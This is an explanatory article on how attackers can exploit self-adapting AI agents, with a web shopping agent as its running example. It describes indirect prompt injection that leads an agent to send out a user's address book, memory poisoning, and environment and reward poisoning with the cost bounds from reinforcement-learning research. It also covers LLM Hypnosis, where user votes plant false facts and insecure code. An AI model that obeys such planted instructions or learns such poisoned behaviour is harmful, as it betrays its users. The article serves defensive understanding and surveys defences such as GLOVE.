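# How attackers can exploit AI agents that keep learning after deployment

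## How a deployed agent changes itself and who can influence the change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions. A person gives it a task, the model picks a step such as opening a web page or running some code, and the surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a closed loop of perceiving and acting. A fixed agent keeps nothing from one task to the next, so it starts each task as the same system. Other agents keep something from each task for later use, such as a note on what worked, a saved procedure, or a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually call such a system a self-evolving agent. A plainer name is self-adapting agent, meaning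 a deployed AI system that acts through tools and changes its own memory, skills, workflow or weights from what it experiences.

Developers choose the data a model learns from before release, but after release a self-adapting agent learns from its environment, which includes web pages, files, messages, users and other agents. This creates a security problem because strangers control much of that environment. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main differences from a fixed agent, since an adversary can influence what the agent learns through the environment without touching the developer's training data.

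### The parts that can change

Surveys identify mostly the same parts of an agent that can change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) both list the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

Changing the model means training it further on the agent's own experience. This need not be expensive. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that low-rank adaptation, a popular method, typically matches full retraining while updating under 1% of the parameters. The change is hard to reverse, however, because nobody can cleanly remove one lesson from the weights the way one deletes a line of text. An operator can restore an earlier copy, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since.

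An agent's memory is mostly text. Short-term memory holds the current task, and long-term memory carries over between sessions. Long-term memory soon outgrows what a model can read at once, so relevant entries have to be selected, a step called retrieval. In the common design, software converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the software converts it too, compares it with every entry (usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists), and copies the K closest entries into the text the model is about to read. A simpler design, the sliding window, keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Neither design checks whether an entry is true or who wrote it.

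A skill is a stored procedure, either written instructions or executable code, that the agent can select for later tasks. The workflow is the sequence of steps the agent follows, including which tools it consults and which checks it runs before acting. Lin and colleagues single out the workflow as dangerous to leave open to change, because the agent can then rewrite any safety check in it.

Researchers disagree about what makes an agent self-evolving. Lin and colleagues require that some signal of success steer the changes, that the changes outlast the session, and that the agent make them without a person approving each one. A system that simply appends every conversation to a store does not meet this definition. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) likewise counts a stored record only if the agent updates and reuses it. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition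 that includes agents with a plain sliding window or a searchable store. The wider definition is better for security because a hostile entry can influence the agent if the agent stores it and later reads it back, whether or not anything scored the entry for usefulness before it was stored.

### The update step

Yang and colleagues give a compact way to write all this down. Call the agent's state S, and let it consist of the model's weights θ and the external memory M:

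$$S = (\theta, M)$$

A session is one continuous piece of work, such as a conversation before the user resets it. Write C(j) for the full record of session j: what the user asked, what the agent did, and everything it read along the way. The update step F then turns the old state and the new record into the state for the next session:

$$S_{j+1} = F(S_j, C_j)$$

Skills and workflow have no symbol of their own here and can go under M. If the weights stay fixed, as they do in the agents that Yang and colleagues attack, only the memory moves:

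$$M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j)$$

Applying the formula twice gives S(j+2) = F(F(S(j), C(j)), C(j+1)), and so on for later sessions. A sentence that the agent read in session j can therefore affect its state in every later session unless some update discards it. The state also affects which pages the agent opens and which buttons it presses, and therefore what the next record will contain, so an early lesson can influence what the agent learns later.

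*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks F into three operations. The agent proposes candidate changes based on what happened, selects one or none of them, and commits the selection to its state. It makes the selection using an estimate of how useful the change will be and whatever safety and permission checks the designers have built in. A lesson's success is evidence only that it was useful on that occasion, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that the lesson is safe and permitted to keep.

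### Why designers want adaptation

Suppose an office uses a web agent to order printer paper from the same online shop every month. After the first successful order, the agent saves its route: search for the product, pick the usual size, open the basket, and press the button at the bottom right to pay. This saves time for several months, until the shop redesigns its site and moves the payment button to a new page behind a menu. The saved route then fails. An agent with a fixed list of steps would fail every month from then on, but a self-adapting agent tries the menu, finds the new page, completes the order, and replaces the old route with the new one.

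Researchers use the term drift for this kind of change, in which the environment changes and makes earlier experience wrong or out of date. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) measures how much drift harms the performance of agents that rely on saved procedures. It has 355 tasks for three web systems (GitLab, the shop software Magento and WordPress). Agents learned skills on one version of each site, then attempted the same tasks on a different version or theme that still had every function the tasks needed. With ASI, a method that saves successful browsing as small programs, the success rate fell from 53.65% on the familiar version to 41.84% on the changed one. It dropped to 15.79% when the researchers also added pop-ups that blocked the agent's clicks. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a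 stronger model may cope better with pop-ups.

Stale skills explain only part of the twelve-point drop in success. On the changed sites, the ASI agents called a saved skill only about once in ten tasks, and most of those calls did not go wrong. Even if all of them had, they could not account for the whole drop. Some of the loss presumably comes from skills that no longer applied and so gave no help, and some from the new version being harder to use. Pop-ups alone brought success down to 24.43% on the unchanged sites, so they did more harm than the redesign.

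It is clearer how a saved procedure breaks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) traces the failure to the labels that ASI's programs use to refer to buttons and links. The browser software assigns new labels when a page loads, so after the first click a later step may point to a different element or to nothing. An agent that looks at the page before each action avoids this problem. Letting the agent revise its skills also helps. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), which introduced ASI, agents did better on unfamiliar websites when they could update old skills or write new ones there.

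An agent can adapt without a lasting change. Chen, Zhou and Li also left the saved skills unchanged and had the agent check at each step which candidate actions the current page would allow. With GPT-5 mini, average success over their six test conditions rose modestly, from 37.90% to 41.26%. This method adds no entry to the skill library for an attacker to corrupt. However, the printer-paper agent would have to find its way around the new menu every month, which is the work that saved routes are meant to avoid.

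### An attacker controls the redesigned page

An attacker might control the shop's new payment page, perhaps because they broke into the site or because the shop lets outside sellers write part of it. The agent's old route has failed, so it searches this page for a new one.

The best-known attack at this point is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in the page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions might be to send the office's address book to a stranger. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

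An attacker can also influence what an agent learns without giving it instructions, by changing which actions succeed. If the obvious button does nothing and the only way to complete an order is through a more expensive seller, the agent will find that path, see the order go through, and save it. The new memory is accurate, because the attacker built the page to work that way. A filter that scans the page for suspicious commands won't detect the attack, because the page contains none. This is environment poisoning, which means deliberately changing what an environment shows, rewards or does so that an agent learns the behaviour an attacker wants. Researchers worked out its mathematics for reinforcement learning before language-model agents became common.

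Either method may or may not have a lasting effect on the agent. Suppose the hidden instructions succeed and the agent sends the address book. If the agent does not update, or its update step keeps nothing from the page, next month's agent is the same as it would have been without the attack. The harm can still be permanent, since the address book cannot be recalled, but the attacker has to attack the agent again to do more. If the update step instead writes the hostile material into memory, S(j+1) differs from what an honest page would have produced, and the attacker can still influence next month's order even after losing control of the page or taking it down. Putting false or harmful material into an agent's long-term memory in this way is called memory poisoning.

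A stored entry affects the agent only when it comes back into use, which in the common design depends on retrieval. A note about a shop's payment page will probably be retrieved when the next task mentions the shop, but probably not when the task is to book a flight. Chen, Feng and colleagues add a further condition they call activation authority, the right of a stored item to influence a later decision. A system may be allowed to remember that the payment page moved but not to treat that memory as an instruction to go there and pay. Few of the steps described so far enforce this difference, and a retrieved entry enters the model's input as text like any other.

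### Exploration by the agent and by the attacker

The agent in the shop explored because its route had failed. Exploration here means trying actions whose results the agent does not know. It is called active probing when the purpose is to find out how the environment now responds. Each attempt adds to the session's record and so to the input of F. It also takes the agent to pages it has never used, when it has reason to distrust its memory. An attacker who can break the old route can therefore choose when the agent explores and, to some extent, where. The January version of *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026), which describes a design for agents that re-test their own memories, warned that malicious actors could exploit active exploration through environment poisoning.

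Attackers explore too, because they do not know in advance what an agent's update step keeps. Someone who wants the printer-paper agent to save a particular route can put up one version of the page, watch what the agent does on its next visit, and change the page. If the agent is sold publicly, they can buy a copy and practise on that. Lin and colleagues include this kind of attacker in their threat model. The attacker can interact with the agent repeatedly, sees its outputs and may know its general design, but cannot see its weights or internal state. How much the attacker learns depends on the feedback available. The owner of a web page sees only the agent's visits to that page, whereas someone who can talk to the agent can ask it what it remembers.

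### Levels of access

What an attacker can do to a self-adapting agent depends heavily on where they stand, and it helps to keep four positions apart.

| Access | What the attacker can do | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a page | Put content where the agent may come across it | Controls the payment page, or a page that the agent opens while looking for it |
| Being an ordinary user | Give the agent tasks and feedback through its normal interface | Shares the office's agent and tells it something false about the shop |
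| Contributing to a shared pool | Add to a collection of memories or skills that other agents draw on | Uploads a ready-made route for the shop |
| Writing directly to storage | Add or edit entries without going through the agent | Alters the saved route in the memory database |

Publishing a web page requires the least access to the agent. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can do only this and cannot see the agent's weights, memory or past conversations. This attacker must wait for the agent to visit the page. An ordinary user doesn't have to wait, but can harm other people only if the agent carries lessons from one user's sessions into another's. If every user has a separate memory, a malicious user mostly poisons their own. A shared memory pool removes that barrier by design, because it is meant to let many agents use what one agent has learned.

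Lin and colleagues group attackers somewhat differently, by the channel they control: the user interface, external data, the signal that scores the agent's success, the supply chain, or a fellow agent. They argue that self-adaptation removes the differences in power between these attackers, because one planted input that survives selection can give a user the kind of lasting hold over the agent that once required tampering with the software before delivery. The argument holds when a hostile input survives selection, but how often one gets through F is an empirical question, and the answer varies from one agent to the next.

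Their list has no tier for writing directly to storage. An experimenter who places a bad entry in the memory database by hand can learn how the agent behaves once the entry is there, but not whether an attacker could get the agent to write it. The resulting attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker intended, is therefore not comparable to one from an experiment in which the attacker had only a web page and the agent had to write the entry itself.

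## Environment poisoning in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. A few equations can describe this process, so researchers can calculate how much an attacker must change to redirect the learning, and when no change will work.

A state is the situation the learner is in, such as a particular page of a shop. An action is something it can do there. The reward R(s, a) is the number it receives for taking action a in state s, and the transition dynamics P(s, a, s′) give the probability that this action leads to state s′. States, actions, rewards and transitions together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state. One common way to score a policy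 is by its average reward per step in the long run:

$$\rho(\pi) = \sum_{s} \mu^{\pi}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$$

Here μ^π(s) is the share of its time that the learner spends in state s when it follows π.

### The attacker's problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, asked how an attacker can make a learner adopt a chosen policy while changing the environment as little as possible. The attacker picks a target policy π† and alters the rewards or the transitions until the target beats every other policy by at least a margin ε. With a hat marking the poisoned environment, the condition is:

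$$\hat\rho(\pi_\dagger) \ge \hat\rho(\pi) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \ne \pi_\dagger$$

The margin matters because learners are imprecise. If the target were ahead by almost nothing, a learner might settle on the runner-up.

Among all the changes that meet this condition, the attacker wants the cheapest. For an attack on rewards, the cost is the size of the difference between the poisoned and the original reward function:

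$$\|\hat R - \bar R\|_p = \Big(\sum_{s,a} |\hat R(s,a) - \bar R(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p = 1 adds up all the changes, while p = ∞ counts only the largest one. Rakhsha and colleagues use small changes as a stand-in for stealth. This is reasonable, but it may fail if a monitor looks for suspicious patterns instead of large changes.

Comparing the target with every other policy would be impractical. An environment with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100 policies. The authors prove that the attacker needs to check only the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in a single state, and there are just 100 of those. For each neighbour, which takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target, they calculate:

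$$\bar\chi_\epsilon(s,a) = \left[\frac{\bar\rho(\text{neighbour}) - \bar\rho(\pi_\dagger) + \epsilon}{\bar\mu^{\text{neighbour}}(s)}\right]^+$$

The bar marks the original environment, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero. This quantity is how much the attacker must lower the reward for action a in state s if nothing else changes. The division is there because a reward in a rarely visited state has little effect on the long-run average, so the attacker has to change it by more.

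An attack on rewards can always succeed if the attacker may set them to any value. Its minimum cost lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\bar\alpha}{2}\,\|\bar\chi_\epsilon\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\hat R - \bar R\|_p \;\le\; \|\bar\chi_\epsilon\|_p$$

The coefficient α measures how much the destinations of different actions overlap. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same places with the same probabilities, and 0 if some pair of actions never leads to the same place.

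Suppose a shopping agent repeatedly chooses between two sellers. Seller A gives a reward of 1.0 and seller B a reward of 0.6, and the attacker wants B to look better by 0.1. If the attacker leaves B's reward alone, A's must appear to be at most 0.5, so χ is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. There is only one state, so α is 1 and the smallest change that works must be between 0.25 and 0.5. If only the largest change to any one reward counts, the attacker can achieve 0.25 by lowering A to 0.75 and raising B to 0.85. Lowering A alone takes a change of 0.5.

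### Changing where actions lead

The attacker can also leave every reward as it is and change the transitions. Seller A still pays 1.0, but choosing A now often sends the agent to another page, where it spends one step before it can buy again. Let q be the probability of this detour and x the reward on the extra page. The average reward from always choosing A becomes:

$$\frac{1.0 + qx}{1 + q}$$

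If the detour gives the agent a reward of −0.2 (x = −0.2), the average falls to 0.5 when q reaches about 0.71, which gives B the required margin. If the reward is 0.2 instead, the average is still 0.6 when the detour is certain (q = 1). That only ties with B, so no choice of q gives the attacker the required margin.

Transition attacks can fail because they can only send the learner to existing states, with the rewards those states already give. When all rewards in the environment lie within ε of one another, changing the transitions cannot create a gap of ε in average reward between policies. Rakhsha and colleagues also require every transition to keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability, so the attacker cannot cut off any state.

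They give a sufficient condition for success. Let V be the value of a state under the target policy, meaning the extra reward the learner can expect from starting there compared with the long-run average. The proof picks the state with the lowest value and redirects unwanted actions towards it. This works if landing there would hurt enough. Write β(s, a) for how much worse off the learner would be if action a led to that worst state, after an allowance for δ, and D for the longest expected journey between two states under the target policy. The attack is feasible if, for every action that needs changing, β is at least ε(1 + D). Its cost is then at most 2‖Λ‖, where

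$$\bar\Lambda(s,a) = \frac{\bar\chi_0(s,a) + \epsilon\,(1 + \bar D)}{\bar\chi_0(s,a) + \bar\beta(s,a)}$$

for the actions that need changing and zero for the rest. The term χ₀ is χ with the margin set to zero. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so Λ is roughly the share of an action's outcomes that the attacker must redirect. Any transition attack that succeeds must cost at least:

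$$\|\hat P - \bar P\|_p \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,\bar\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{\|\bar\chi_0\|_\infty}{\|\bar V^{\pi_\dagger}\|_\infty}$$

This lower bound falls when state values are large. If an environment has a very bad state, the attacker may need to change the odds of reaching it only slightly.

### Planners and learners

The cost measure used so far suits attacks on an offline planner, an agent that computes the best policy from a complete model of its environment, because the attacker poisons that model only once. An online learner has to discover the rewards and transitions by acting, so the attacker falsifies its feedback step by step, and each falsification adds to the cost.

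This changes which attack on the two sellers requires less total change to the rewards. An attacker who moves both rewards by 0.25 has to do so on every step for as long as the attack lasts, because the learner receives a false reward whichever seller it picks. Lowering only A's reward takes a larger change, 0.5, but only on steps when the learner picks A, and these become rarer as the learner settles on B.

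A learner's regret is the reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Rakhsha and colleagues consider learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, which most well-studied algorithms guarantee. They show that the expected number of steps on which such a learner departs from the target is at most:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\,\|V^{\pi_\dagger}\|_\infty\Big)$$

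Here μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour policy spends in the state where it differs from the target. With two sellers and one state, μ_max is 1 and the V term is zero, so a margin of 0.1 allows ten choices of A for each unit of regret. If regret grows as the square root of T, the figures are:

| Steps | Choices of A, at most | Total cost of lowering only A | Total cost of moving both rewards |
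|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 250,000 |

When the attacker lowers only A, the total amount of tampering still rises, but the amount per step falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Quickly giving up on poor actions makes a learner effective, but it also lets an attacker mislead it with little tampering.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in a chain of four states, where the agent could move left or right and the target policy was to always go right. Moves succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random state. Against the planner, reward attacks always worked, though they required larger changes as the margin ε grew, while transition attacks became impossible once ε passed 0.85. Against an online learner using UCRL, an algorithm with guaranteed low regret, attacks that left the target policy's rewards and transitions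 unchanged made the learner follow that policy, and the average change needed per step shrank over time. Attacks that altered those rewards or transitions required the attacker to keep making changes at every step. Computing an attack took seconds or less for four states and under three minutes for the slowest type with 100 states. The environments were tiny, and the attacker knew them completely.

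In the extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can change rewards and transitions together, which could cost much less than changing either alone. The paper adds a navigation task with nine states and a second learner that uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's worth. This learner kept exploring at a constant rate of 0.001, and the attacker's average cost levelled off instead of continuing to fall. In the two-seller example, an agent that tried A once in every thousand steps would cost the attacker 0.0005 per step indefinitely.

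Continued exploration does not protect the agent while the attacker can falsify every result, because each visit to A still seems to give a reward of 0.5. Once the attacker leaves, exploration helps because the agent sees A's true reward of 1.0 and can eventually go back to choosing A. An agent that had stopped trying A would never find out. Memory that an agent revises by probing, as in GLOVE, also depends on the agent being able to observe true results.

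### Attackers who do not know the environment

A real attacker rarely has a complete model of the victim's environment. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, studied an attacker who cannot act in the environment and learns about it only by eavesdropping on the victim. In each round, the victim collects a batch of experience with its current policy and updates the policy on that batch. The attacker sees the batch before the update and may alter its states, actions or rewards. It can poison only a limited number of rounds and make only limited changes in each.

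The attacker has to decide when to use this budget. The method, VA2C-P, keeps an imitation of the victim's policy and simulates the coming update twice, once with the clean batch and once with a poisoned one. If the two resulting policies differ a lot compared with earlier rounds, the update is fragile and the attacker poisons it. To decide how to alter the data, the attacker trains its own estimate of how much reward each state leads to, using the true experience, which the victim doesn't see in poisoned rounds.

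Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on four learning algorithms and five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged figure walk. It lowered the victims' rewards more than random tampering, which sometimes raised them. On two tasks, it also taught the victim to keep going right regardless of the state. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew the victim's learning algorithm but could not see its policy. The attacker also needs to rewrite the training record before each poisoned update, which requires far more access than publishing a web page gives.

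In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed U2, an attack that actively probes an environment through a series of learners that enter it one after another. The attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithms, but sees each learner's states, actions and true rewards and can replace the reward before the learner receives it. U2 gives the first learners a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever they do. This makes all actions equally good, so a competent learner has to try each many times to rule out that one is slightly better. The learners therefore explore the environment thoroughly while the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

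The attacker uses these records to work out which environments fit the evidence, then computes a reward change that would force the target policy in all of them. The less certain the attacker is, the larger this change must be. If the attacker knows only that A's reward is between 0.95 and 1.05 and B's is between 0.55 and 0.65, A's reward has to fall by 0.6 to guarantee the result. With exact knowledge, a cut of 0.5 would be enough. More probing narrows the ranges, but the learners used for it do not follow the target. U2 stops probing when the extra reward change, compared with a fully informed attack, falls below a chosen limit. The number of learners needed for probing grows only with the logarithm of the total number, so with enough learners the attack performs nearly as well on average as a fully informed one.

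This result is a theorem about small environments that every learner can explore completely. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) report experiments with neural-network learners. Their attacker led agents to various target policies on a limited attack budget, without knowing the environment's dynamics or the learning algorithm. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who leaves the rewards unchanged and instead alters the agent's actions before they reach the environment, seeing only states, actions and rewards.

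### Poisoning by taking part

The attackers described so far all tamper with a signal. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies one who instead takes part in the victim's environment and behaves so that the target policy becomes the victim's best response. This attacker doesn't falsify rewards or change the environment's rules. The paper measures how far the attacker's behaviour departs from what that participant would normally do, and treats smaller departures as better for the attacker.

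Their smallest example is a matching game. The attacker plays a or b. The victim can also play a or b, earning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or sit out and earn a fixed amount r. Normally the attacker always plays a, so the victim learns to play a. To get the victim to sit out instead, the attacker's best option is to play a and b with equal probability, since any other mix would let the victim match more than half the time. Playing either a or b then earns the victim 0.5 on average, so the attack works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. If r is 0.4, nothing the attacker plays can make sitting out the victim's best choice, whereas an attacker who could rewrite rewards would raise r.

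In larger environments, it can be hard even to tell whether such an attack exists. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. This limits an attacker who wants to know for certain whether an attack exists more than one who simply searches for an attack that works. The problem becomes easy when the attacker's actions affect the victim's rewards but not where the victim goes next.

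Their search methods did find attacks. In a simulated warehouse, the victim decided how much stock to buy and the attacker was the source of demand. By ordering in an unusual pattern, the attacker could teach the victim a fixed restocking rule. Attacks were harder to find, and sometimes the search found none, when the attacker had less influence over demand or when the victim was a less exact optimiser, which needs a wider margin before it reliably picks the target. In a separate continuous task, two agents moved towards a goal and the attacker taught the victim to stop short of it. Of the attacks discussed so far, this kind is closest to what a seller on a real marketplace could do, because a seller can legitimately change prices, stock and delivery times and needs no access to the agent's data.

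### What robust learning can guarantee

A simple defence is to restrict rewards to a fixed range, as a five-star rating does. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rangi, Xu and colleagues studied rewards between 0 and 1 and an attacker who interferes only when the learner departs from the policy the attacker wants. They proved that such an attacker cannot make the learner adopt certain policies by changing only the rewards.

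A two-step task shows why. On the first page, action A leads to a second page worth 0.9, while the attacker's preferred action B gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to a second page worth another 0.1. The attacker can report a reward of 0 for A, the lowest allowed, but A still brings 0.9 in total and B only 0.2. If the attacker can instead change actions but not rewards, it can carry out B whenever the learner chooses A. Both choices then bring 0.2, so the learner has no reason to prefer B. With both powers, the attacker can carry out B when the learner chooses A and report a reward of 0 for it. A then seems to bring only 0.1 in total, so the learner prefers B.

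Rangi and colleagues prove that an attacker who manipulates both the feedback and the effects of the agent's actions can impose any target policy on any learner with near-optimal regret, without knowing anything about the environment. The total manipulation required grows roughly as √T. Bounded rewards therefore stop some attacks by someone who controls only the feedback, but not attacks by someone who also controls what the agent's actions do, as the owner of a web page often can.

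Corruption-robust algorithms try to limit the damage whatever the attacker does, as long as the total amount of tampering stays small. Rangi and colleagues cite the guarantee for BARBAR-RL, an algorithm from 2021. If C is the total corruption of rewards and transitions, its regret against the true best policy is of order:

$$\sqrt{T} + C^2$$

Over a million steps, ignoring constants, C = 100 gives a regret bound of about 11,000, or 1.1% of the number of steps. With C = 1,000, the bound exceeds a million and guarantees nothing, even though 1,000 units is only 0.1% of the corruption needed to change every reward by the full range. The guarantee stops being useful when C is around √T, the same order of magnitude at which the combined attack succeeds. This means that the attack cannot, in general, succeed with much less corruption, and that the guarantee holds only for a small amount of tampering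 over a long run.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) proposes another defence, which assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target ahead by the margin. The agent considers which true rewards such an attack could have turned into the ones it sees, and picks the policy that does best in the worst of these cases. An agent that sees B ahead of A by exactly 0.1 would therefore take into account that an attack could have created the lead. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker changes more than necessary.

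Certified methods give a guarantee for a particular decision. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides a fixed collection of recorded trajectories into separate groups, trains a policy on each, and lets the policies vote on the action. Each planted trajectory falls into one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. If 35 of 50 policies vote for A and 15 for B, an attacker has to corrupt at least ten to produce a tie, so nine planted trajectories cannot change the decision. The certificate covers training on recorded data and holds however harmful each planted trajectory is, provided there are few enough of them. It offers little to an agent that learns from a single website, where the attacker can poison every visit.

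### Models whose weights change in use

The learners in these proofs repeatedly visit a manageable number of states. A language model almost never sees the same conversation twice, and one update can change its answers to many questions, so neither the bounds on how much tampering an attack needs nor the robustness guarantees apply directly. But if live feedback serves as the reward, whoever supplies it can still make an unwanted behaviour look like the best one. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues identified recommendation systems and virtual assistants as vulnerable for this reason, but did not attack any.

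*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack by an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker prompts the model to give sometimes a false answer and sometimes a normal one, and votes for the false one. After the researchers trained the model on these votes, it gave the false answer more often, even to prompts that contained nothing malicious. They used this method to plant invented facts and fake financial news, and to make the model write code with security flaws. Much as in the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues, the attacker controls both the model's behaviour and the reward for it. The attack affects other users because they all share the same model weights.

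Some models also adjust themselves without feedback. In test-time adaptation, a model tunes itself to the inputs it is processing, for example when a camera system encounters fog that was absent from its training images. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, slipped a small share of malicious images into a batch and caused the model to misclassify other, unaltered images in the same batch. The damage can outlast the batch only if the system keeps adapting from the changed weights instead of restoring the original ones.

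The damage an attacker can do depends on how much of the training signal they control. A provider that trains on votes from millions of accounts can keep the corrupted share small by capping each account's influence, provided the attacker cannot easily open more accounts. An office agent that tunes its weights on its own purchases from one shop has no majority of honest sources to dilute a bad signal, so it has to be protected by limits on what it may learn.

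## An agent that re-tests its memory: the GLOVE system

An agent that keeps its lessons as text can check them against its environment and delete any that no longer hold. Agents need such checks because an out-of-date memory looks the same as a good one when the agent retrieves it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) calls these memories stale but confident, and recommends treating each memory as a hypothesis until the agent has rechecked it. The coding agent Claude Code, for example, keeps lasting notes about a project but can search and read the current files before relying on those notes.

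GLOVE, short for Global Verifier, applies the same idea to actions. Yin and Du designed it as an addition to an agent's existing memory, for situations where nobody tells the agent which memories are still right. When an action has an unexpected result, the agent repeats it to find out what the action does now.

### From a surprising result to a new memory

GLOVE records each experience as a state s, an action a and the state s′ that followed. Suppose the printer-paper agent has pressed the shop's payment button 20 times, reaching a confirmation page 19 times and an error page once. It now presses the button again and gets the error page.

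GLOVE first searches the stored experiences D for those in which the agent took the same action in a matching state:

$$\mathcal{N}(e_t) = \{\, e_k \in D : s_k \sim s_t \ \text{and}\ a_k = a_t \,\}$$

Here e_t is the new experience, and ∼ means that two states count as the same. Designers choose the matching rule for each task. On a game board, two positions match only if they are identical, while in a web shop GLOVE compares selected details, such as a product's colour and size. If the rule is too loose, the agent wastes steps on verification. When Yin and Du left out all such details, it spent nearly 39 verification steps per task. Keeping only some of them cut this to about 1.5 and raised the average reward from 0.41 to 0.68. If no stored experience matches, GLOVE treats the new one as exploration and does not test it.

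The next step is the surprise test. GLOVE calculates how often the new result appears among the matching records, and counts it as surprising if that share is below a cut-off c:

$$\hat Q_{\text{hist}}(s'_t \mid s_t, a_t) < c$$

The error page makes up 5% of the agent's records, which is below a cut-off of 10%, so it counts as surprising. A single surprise may only be a temporary fault, so GLOVE can wait until the same action in the same state has produced several surprises in a row. If the button normally fails 5% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the chance that the next three presses all fail is only 1 in 8,000.

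After enough surprises, the agent starts active probing. It repeats the action from the same state a set number of times and records the results. Yin and Du call the share of probes that gave each result the relative truth. It estimates how the environment behaves now, with no outside authority to confirm it. If all ten probes of the payment button lead to the error page, the relative truth is that the button leads to an error.

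GLOVE then replaces all the old matching records with the new summary. When the agent next plans an order, it reads that the button fails and can look for another way to pay.

### How much evidence the agent needs

Yin and Du prove two theorems about how reliable these estimates are. Both assume that results are independent and that their probabilities stay fixed while the agent collects them, as with repeated rolls of the same die.

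The first theorem covers the stored records. Let n be the number of matching records, Q the true probability of a result, and δ the chance of error that the designer accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ:

$$|\hat Q_{\text{hist}} - Q| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 20 records and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.30, so the stored share could be wrong by 30 percentage points. The agent needs 1,000 records to bring this down to about 4. The theorem limits false alarms only for common results. With 20 records and a cut-off of 0.1, a result whose true probability is at least 0.4 will look surprising no more than 5% of the time. A truly rare result will often look surprising when it occurs, so it helps to wait for several surprising results in a row.

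The second theorem gives the number of probes, m. If an action has K possible results, and the errors in their estimated probabilities should add up to no more than d, the agent needs:

$$m \ge \frac{2\,(K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{d^2}$$

For two possible results, a total error of 0.2 and 95% confidence, this comes to 219.1, so the agent needs 220 probes. It then knows each of the two probabilities to within 0.1. Halving the permitted error would require about four times as many probes.

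An agent needs far less evidence in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result. Any result that differs from the stored one reveals a change, and a single probe identifies the new result.

### When the agent cannot safely repeat an action

GLOVE has a slower mode for actions that are costly, irreversible or dangerous, such as payments. Instead of repeating the action, it suppresses the contradicted memory and waits for evidence that the agent can gather safely. This evidence may come from a later task that involves the same action, a substitute check, or delayed feedback. The printer-paper agent could, for example, look for the order in its account history instead of placing it again. Yin and Du acknowledge that recovery can take longer this way, and that the replacement memory may remain incomplete if safe evidence is scarce.

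The researchers tried this mode on a small wheeled robot, JetRover, in a maze of cardboard boxes. The robot learned where to find a blue block, and they then swapped it with a green one. With fixed memory, the robot kept returning to the old place. With GLOVE, it recognised that the block there was the wrong one, updated its memory and found the blue block again. Moving the block a few centimetres or adding an obstacle to the corridor did not confuse it. The robot had a ready-made map and a single simple task, so this shows only that the method can work on physical equipment.

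### What agents lose by not adapting

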